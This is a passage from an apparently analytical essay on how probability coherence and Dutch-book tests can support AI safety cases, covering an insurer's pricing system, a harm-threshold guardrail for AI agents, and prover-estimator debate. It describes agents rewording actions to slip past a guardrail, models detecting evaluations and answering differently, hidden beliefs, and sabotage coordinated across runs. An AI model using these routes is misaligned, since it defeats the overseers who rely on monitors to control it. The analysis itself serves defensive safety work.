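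| Stakes | $1 million of gross stakes in total, across all customers | Doubling every bet would double the loss |
| Loss bound | A guaranteed profit of 0.002 per dollar of gross stake | Almost any system would fail, because tiny conflicts are so common |
| Duration | 90 days, or until anything in the first row changes | Old tests would seem to support a new system |

If the claim is true, a Dutch book can cost the insurer at most 0.002 × $1,000,000, or $2,000. Spreading bets across sites doesn't help the bettor, because any rainfall at one site is logically compatible with any rainfall at another. The limit for all the lists combined is therefore the same as the limit for the worst list.

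The stake limit is essential because, as Filbry and colleagues point out, a bettor could otherwise make any sure gain as large as they like by multiplying every stake.

The $2,000 covers only bets placed between one update of the weather data and the next. A bettor might also profit from the way the system changes its mind. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a formula for a bettor who exploits the difference between a system's present valuation and the valuation it should expect to have, on average, after updating. If $D$ is the distance between the two probability distributions, and the system cannot lose more than it owns, the largest fraction of its wealth that the bettor can be sure of taking is

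$$\frac{D}{1 + D}$$

Suppose the system gives rain a probability of 0.5 today, but its plans for updating imply that its probability tomorrow will average 0.6. Then $D$ is 0.1, and the bettor can take one eleventh of the system's wealth, or about 9 per cent. The insurer would need a separate bound for such bets, because the 0.002 is a fraction of gross stakes, not of wealth.

### Lost money and manipulation

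Feakins and colleagues would ask what harm the claim is meant to prevent before asking whether a $2,000 loss is acceptable. For the insurer, the most obvious harm is losing money. This is a modest hazard, and the claim covers only part of it, because a customer with a better weather forecast can take far more than $2,000 from an insurer whose prices are perfectly coherent.

The claim also covers only some kinds of manipulation. If the approved ways of asking include irrelevant remarks, it limits what a customer can gain by pushing two related prices in incompatible directions. But suppose a customer persuades the system that the chance of rain is 0.1 when it is really 0.3. If the system lowers every price for rain and raises every price for dry weather to match, its prices stay coherent, and only a check on accuracy would reveal the problem. The customer can then spend $100 on 1,000 tickets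 that each pay $1 if it rains, and expect to collect $300.

### When a probability decides whether an action is safe

The stakes are higher when people use an AI system's probabilities to control other AI systems. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes a guardrail that would reject an agent's proposed action if the predicted risk of harm is too high. The guardrail would use Scientist AI, a system that LawZero is designing to predict without pursuing goals. Scientist AI's central part, the Predictor, learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe given the training data. Separate software compares the predicted risk with a threshold.

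An untrusted agent can exploit inconsistent probabilities in this guardrail much as a bettor would, though without placing a bet. Suppose the guardrail rejects any action to which it assigns more than a 1 per cent chance of harm. If it assigns an action a 3 per cent chance under one description and a 0.4 per cent chance under another with the same meaning, the agent can submit the second description and get the action approved.

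A limit on guaranteed profit is a poor safeguard here, because a gap of 0.004 counts as trivial wherever it occurs. Suppose a system gives an action a 0.004 probability of harm under one description and 0.0001 under another. A bettor's guaranteed profit is 0.00195 per unit of gross stake, which would satisfy the insurer's claim. Yet the odds of harm differ by a factor of 40, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 per cent would block the action under the first description but not the second. Bengio and colleagues state their threshold in log-odds. On that scale the gap is 3.7, ten times the average gap that Potash found for the least coherent of seven recent models. A safety case for a guardrail should therefore state its tolerance in log-odds too.

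The argument by Bengio and colleagues relies on more than coherence. They consider harms that a Predictor could cause only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the Predictors with a given training loss would do this, and they see no reason for training to favour those few, because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but they have not measured either.

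Coherence makes deception harder. The Predictor can explain an answer through intermediate statements, each with its own probability, and the training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities. A false answer of "this is harmless" would then have to agree with the probabilities of all the statements that explain it. How to achieve this consistency is still an open question. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists consistency within and between hypotheses as a central problem for Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues themselves expect that a real Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution.

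Their safety argument also excludes adversarial questions, human misuse, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. An agent is asking adversarial questions when it rewords its proposal until the guardrail approves it. LawZero wants to use Scientist AI to monitor frontier systems, so a separate claim about resistance to rewording would fill an important gap.

### Probabilities in a debate

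Prover-estimator debate, the kind of debate Buhl and colleagues had in mind, gives probabilities a different role. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to help humans train AI systems on questions too hard for humans to judge. A prover answers a question and breaks the argument for its answer into subclaims. An estimator assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim to break down further, and the process repeats until the remaining question is simple enough for a human to judge.

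At each stage the prover can say that the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low. Suppose the estimator gave a probability of 0.2 to "this program works". The prover then offers two subclaims that together would establish it, and the estimator gives a probability of 0.5 that both are true. If the prover says that 0.2 was too low, it earns 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight for that round. This is like a bettor buying a ticket from the estimator at 0.2 that the estimator now values at 0.5.

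The prover earns this reward whether or not the program works. If the estimator were often inconsistent, training would teach the prover to look for inconsistencies instead of giving correct answers. This corrupted training signal could affect every later use of the prover.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid this without solving the subproblems itself. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, and neither side can tell which one of them is false. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little. In general, the estimator's probabilities need only be good enough that this prover cannot, on average, tell them from the truth. Like the insurer's claim, this standard is defined against a particular opponent. It is also stricter than a ban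 on Dutch books, because it limits the prover's average gain and not just its guaranteed gain.

The method has two limitations. The computation that the proof allows the estimator grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per step, so each step can contain only a few subclaims. An honest prover is also guaranteed to succeed only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims barely change the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. An argument that fails if any one of its hundred steps is slightly doubtful is much less stable, and the estimator can defeat it even if it is correct.

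Buhl and colleagues also point out that a prover might use a term in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks true but the argument is invalid. Prover-estimator debate doesn't penalize this inconsistency, so a safety case that relies on this form of debate would need a further check that each term keeps its meaning throughout the argument.

### Evidence for the insurer's claim

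The insurer could support its top claim with four others: the system meets the bound on the lists tested, it meets the bound on everything else in scope, it trades at the prices it gives in tests, and software enforces the limits on stakes and claims.

Evidence for the bound on tested lists can be very strong, because a linear program like the one in Andrews and Sarkar's tests either finds the best Dutch book or proves that none exists. The insurer can run it before anyone knows how much rain will fall. But the insurer must use the worst result, not the average. For example, a bettor's average profit from Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model across two formats was 0.064, but on 13 per cent of claims it was over 0.25.

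The insurer also has to read the prices correctly. In one of Dragonevskiy's runs, a model's reasoning mode took up the position where he expected the first word of the answer, so he measured the wrong thing, and his automatic filter missed the mistake. He recommends setting every part of the audit in advance, including the model's weights, the ways of asking and the rule for acting on the result. He also recommends never letting the opponent the model was trained against carry out the audit.

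To estimate how often untested cases might fail, the insurer could run 3,000 tests, each with a site, a day and a way of asking drawn at random. Suppose every test meets the bound. If a fraction $f$ of all cases fail, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1 - f)^{3000}$. This falls to 5 per cent when $f$ is about 0.001, so the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of cases fail. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million cases fail would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

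These figures assume that customers ask questions at random, which a bettor would not do. Suppose one case in 2,000 fails. The insurer's 3,000 tests have a 22 per cent chance of missing every failure, but a bettor who automates 10,000 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, and can then put the whole stake on that failure.

The number of possible wordings makes this worse. The insurer has 4,500 lists over the 90 days. If there are 1,000 ways of asking about each, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that every list has one bad wording. A bettor who found enough of them could use up the $1 million limit. If each conflict were worth 10 cents per dollar, the sure loss would be $100,000, 50 times the amount in the top claim. UK AISI describes the same problem for harmful behaviour in general. A system that misbehaves only when its supervisors are sure to miss it may do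 so too rarely for ordinary random sampling to detect.

The insurer therefore needs to combine random tests with a deliberate search, paying people or training AI systems to find the worst cases. If the search fails, that is evidence only about what those searchers can find, and others might still succeed.

Better engineering could make much of this testing unnecessary. The insurer's software could obtain one price for each of the 14 claims, adjust the prices to the nearest coherent values, and quote those values in every session until new weather data arrived. Rewording a claim would then not change its price, and the only remaining incoherence would come from rounding. This is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want, because the insurer would have removed a hazard rather than failed to find one. The same approach would not work for a guardrail that judges actions described in ordinary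 language, because it has no fixed list of claims.

Evidence that looks conclusive can contain mistakes too. A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the prover-estimator paper. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors. A safety case that relies on a proof should record who has checked the proof and whether its assumptions hold for the real system.

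### What could defeat the case?

The most basic defeater is that the system might state one probability and act on another. The insurer can largely rule this out by having software calculate every trade from the stated price, so that the model never makes the decision itself. A guardrail can work the same way. But this doesn't show that the model reports everything it has worked out. It might represent a danger internally and still give a low probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that their Predictor has to express its reasons in statements that people can inspect, but admit that beliefs it cannot put into words could escape this check.

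A model might also answer consistently only when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems can sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Ordinary customers rarely ask for the probability of a claim and then of its negation, so a test that does this in one session is easy to spot. An evaluator could instead look for conflicts among answers the model has already given to different customers. Those answers come from real use, so there was no test to detect, but this method covers only the questions that customers happen to ask.

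Coherent but false beliefs would pass all these tests. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* also notes that a Dutch book does not show that either of the conflicting predictions is inaccurate. In Potash's experiments, even answers that closely fitted a model's other answers were off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, depending on the model. Near a probability of 0.5, that is about 5 to 10 percentage points. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about accuracy, supported by evidence from outcomes.

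A guardrail against rare disasters cannot get such evidence every day, as the insurer can from its rain gauges. If the guardrail gave each of 3,000 actions a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm, and the true chance were five times as high, there would still be a 22 per cent probability that none of them caused harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors become vanishingly rare with enough training, if the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior on the questions it meets in use. Their result is an average over those questions, so an agent that searches for such errors might still find some.

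New claims are easier to handle. The insurer's software can refuse to trade on any claim outside the 14 on each list. If a system has to answer open questions, Dragonevskiy suggests generating closely related claims, checking them for a Dutch book before releasing the answer, and withholding the answer if the check finds one. This makes the system slower and sometimes unhelpful, and it can miss conflicts with claims that nobody thought to generate.

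Model updates invalidate the evidence unless the insurer repeats the tests. Even a careful update can briefly produce conflicting prices. If half the customers get a price of 0.6 from the old version while the rest get 0.5 from the new one, a bettor can buy at 0.5, sell at 0.6 and guarantee a profit of 0.05 per unit of gross stake. The insurer can avoid this by switching everyone at once. Updates are a harder problem for the debate sketch, which relies on retraining the agent throughout its use to keep it honest. Tests done before deployment would soon be out of date, so each update would need to pass a set of tests before it took effect.

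Monitoring helps with all of these defeaters except coherent falsehood. Software could ask the model a sample of live questions in more than one way and send any large conflict between its answers to a person. Potash's results suggest how many cases that person would have to review. The gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other numbers exceeded 0.5 in log-odds on 2 of 130 questions for GPT-6.1 Sol, but on 32 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The person would have to examine each question afresh, because they couldn't tell from the gap which number was wrong. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of such cases, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer was usually better.

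Monitoring also takes time, and damage can occur before anyone responds. Buhl and colleagues call a setting "low-stakes" if the most harm one decision can do, times the number of decisions before the next correction, is small compared with everything at stake. If the insurer lets bettors stake at most $10,000 an hour and checks its prices every hour, an undetected conflict can cost it no more than $10,000 before the next check.

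### Yudkowsky's warning

Yudkowsky warns against relying on the assumption that an advanced system will have removed its own incoherence, although his Arbital page gives the best-known argument for expecting this. Unless the probability is extremely high, he writes, the assumption "should not be a load bearing premise of a safe development methodology" without further safeguards. Using it to fill gaps in the evidence would make it load-bearing, because the safety case would fail without it.

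He bases this warning on the exceptions he allows to his own argument, such as unusual designs and a possible unknown alternative to probability theory. He argues that a safe method should not fail catastrophically if such an alternative exists. The warning also applies to methods that need an advanced system to stay incoherent, since the incoherence would have to survive both the training that produced the system and the system's own attempts to improve itself.

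The warning concerns an assumption about advanced systems in general, so it doesn't rule out using measurements of a particular system. But measurements also leave gaps, and a developer can test how much the safety case depends on them by removing every claim about coherence. For the insurer, the limit on stakes would remain, and the most it could lose on its bets would rise from $2,000 to $1 million. If it could not survive that loss, it should lower the limit.

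Buhl and colleagues include a similar fallback in their fourth claim. They assume that every error the agent makes is as harmful as possible, and argue that the datacentre's restrictions still prevent disaster because effective sabotage would take many bad actions. If the agent took 2,000 actions in a run and 0.1 per cent were bad, it would average two bad actions, too few if sabotage needed 20. The calculation fails if the agent can coordinate across runs, so the company resets the datacentre between them.

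A guardrail has no such margin if a single action it approves could cause a catastrophe. The safety case would then depend on the guardrail's probabilities, even if they had passed every test, unless something else, such as human approval or isolation from outside networks, could still stop the action.
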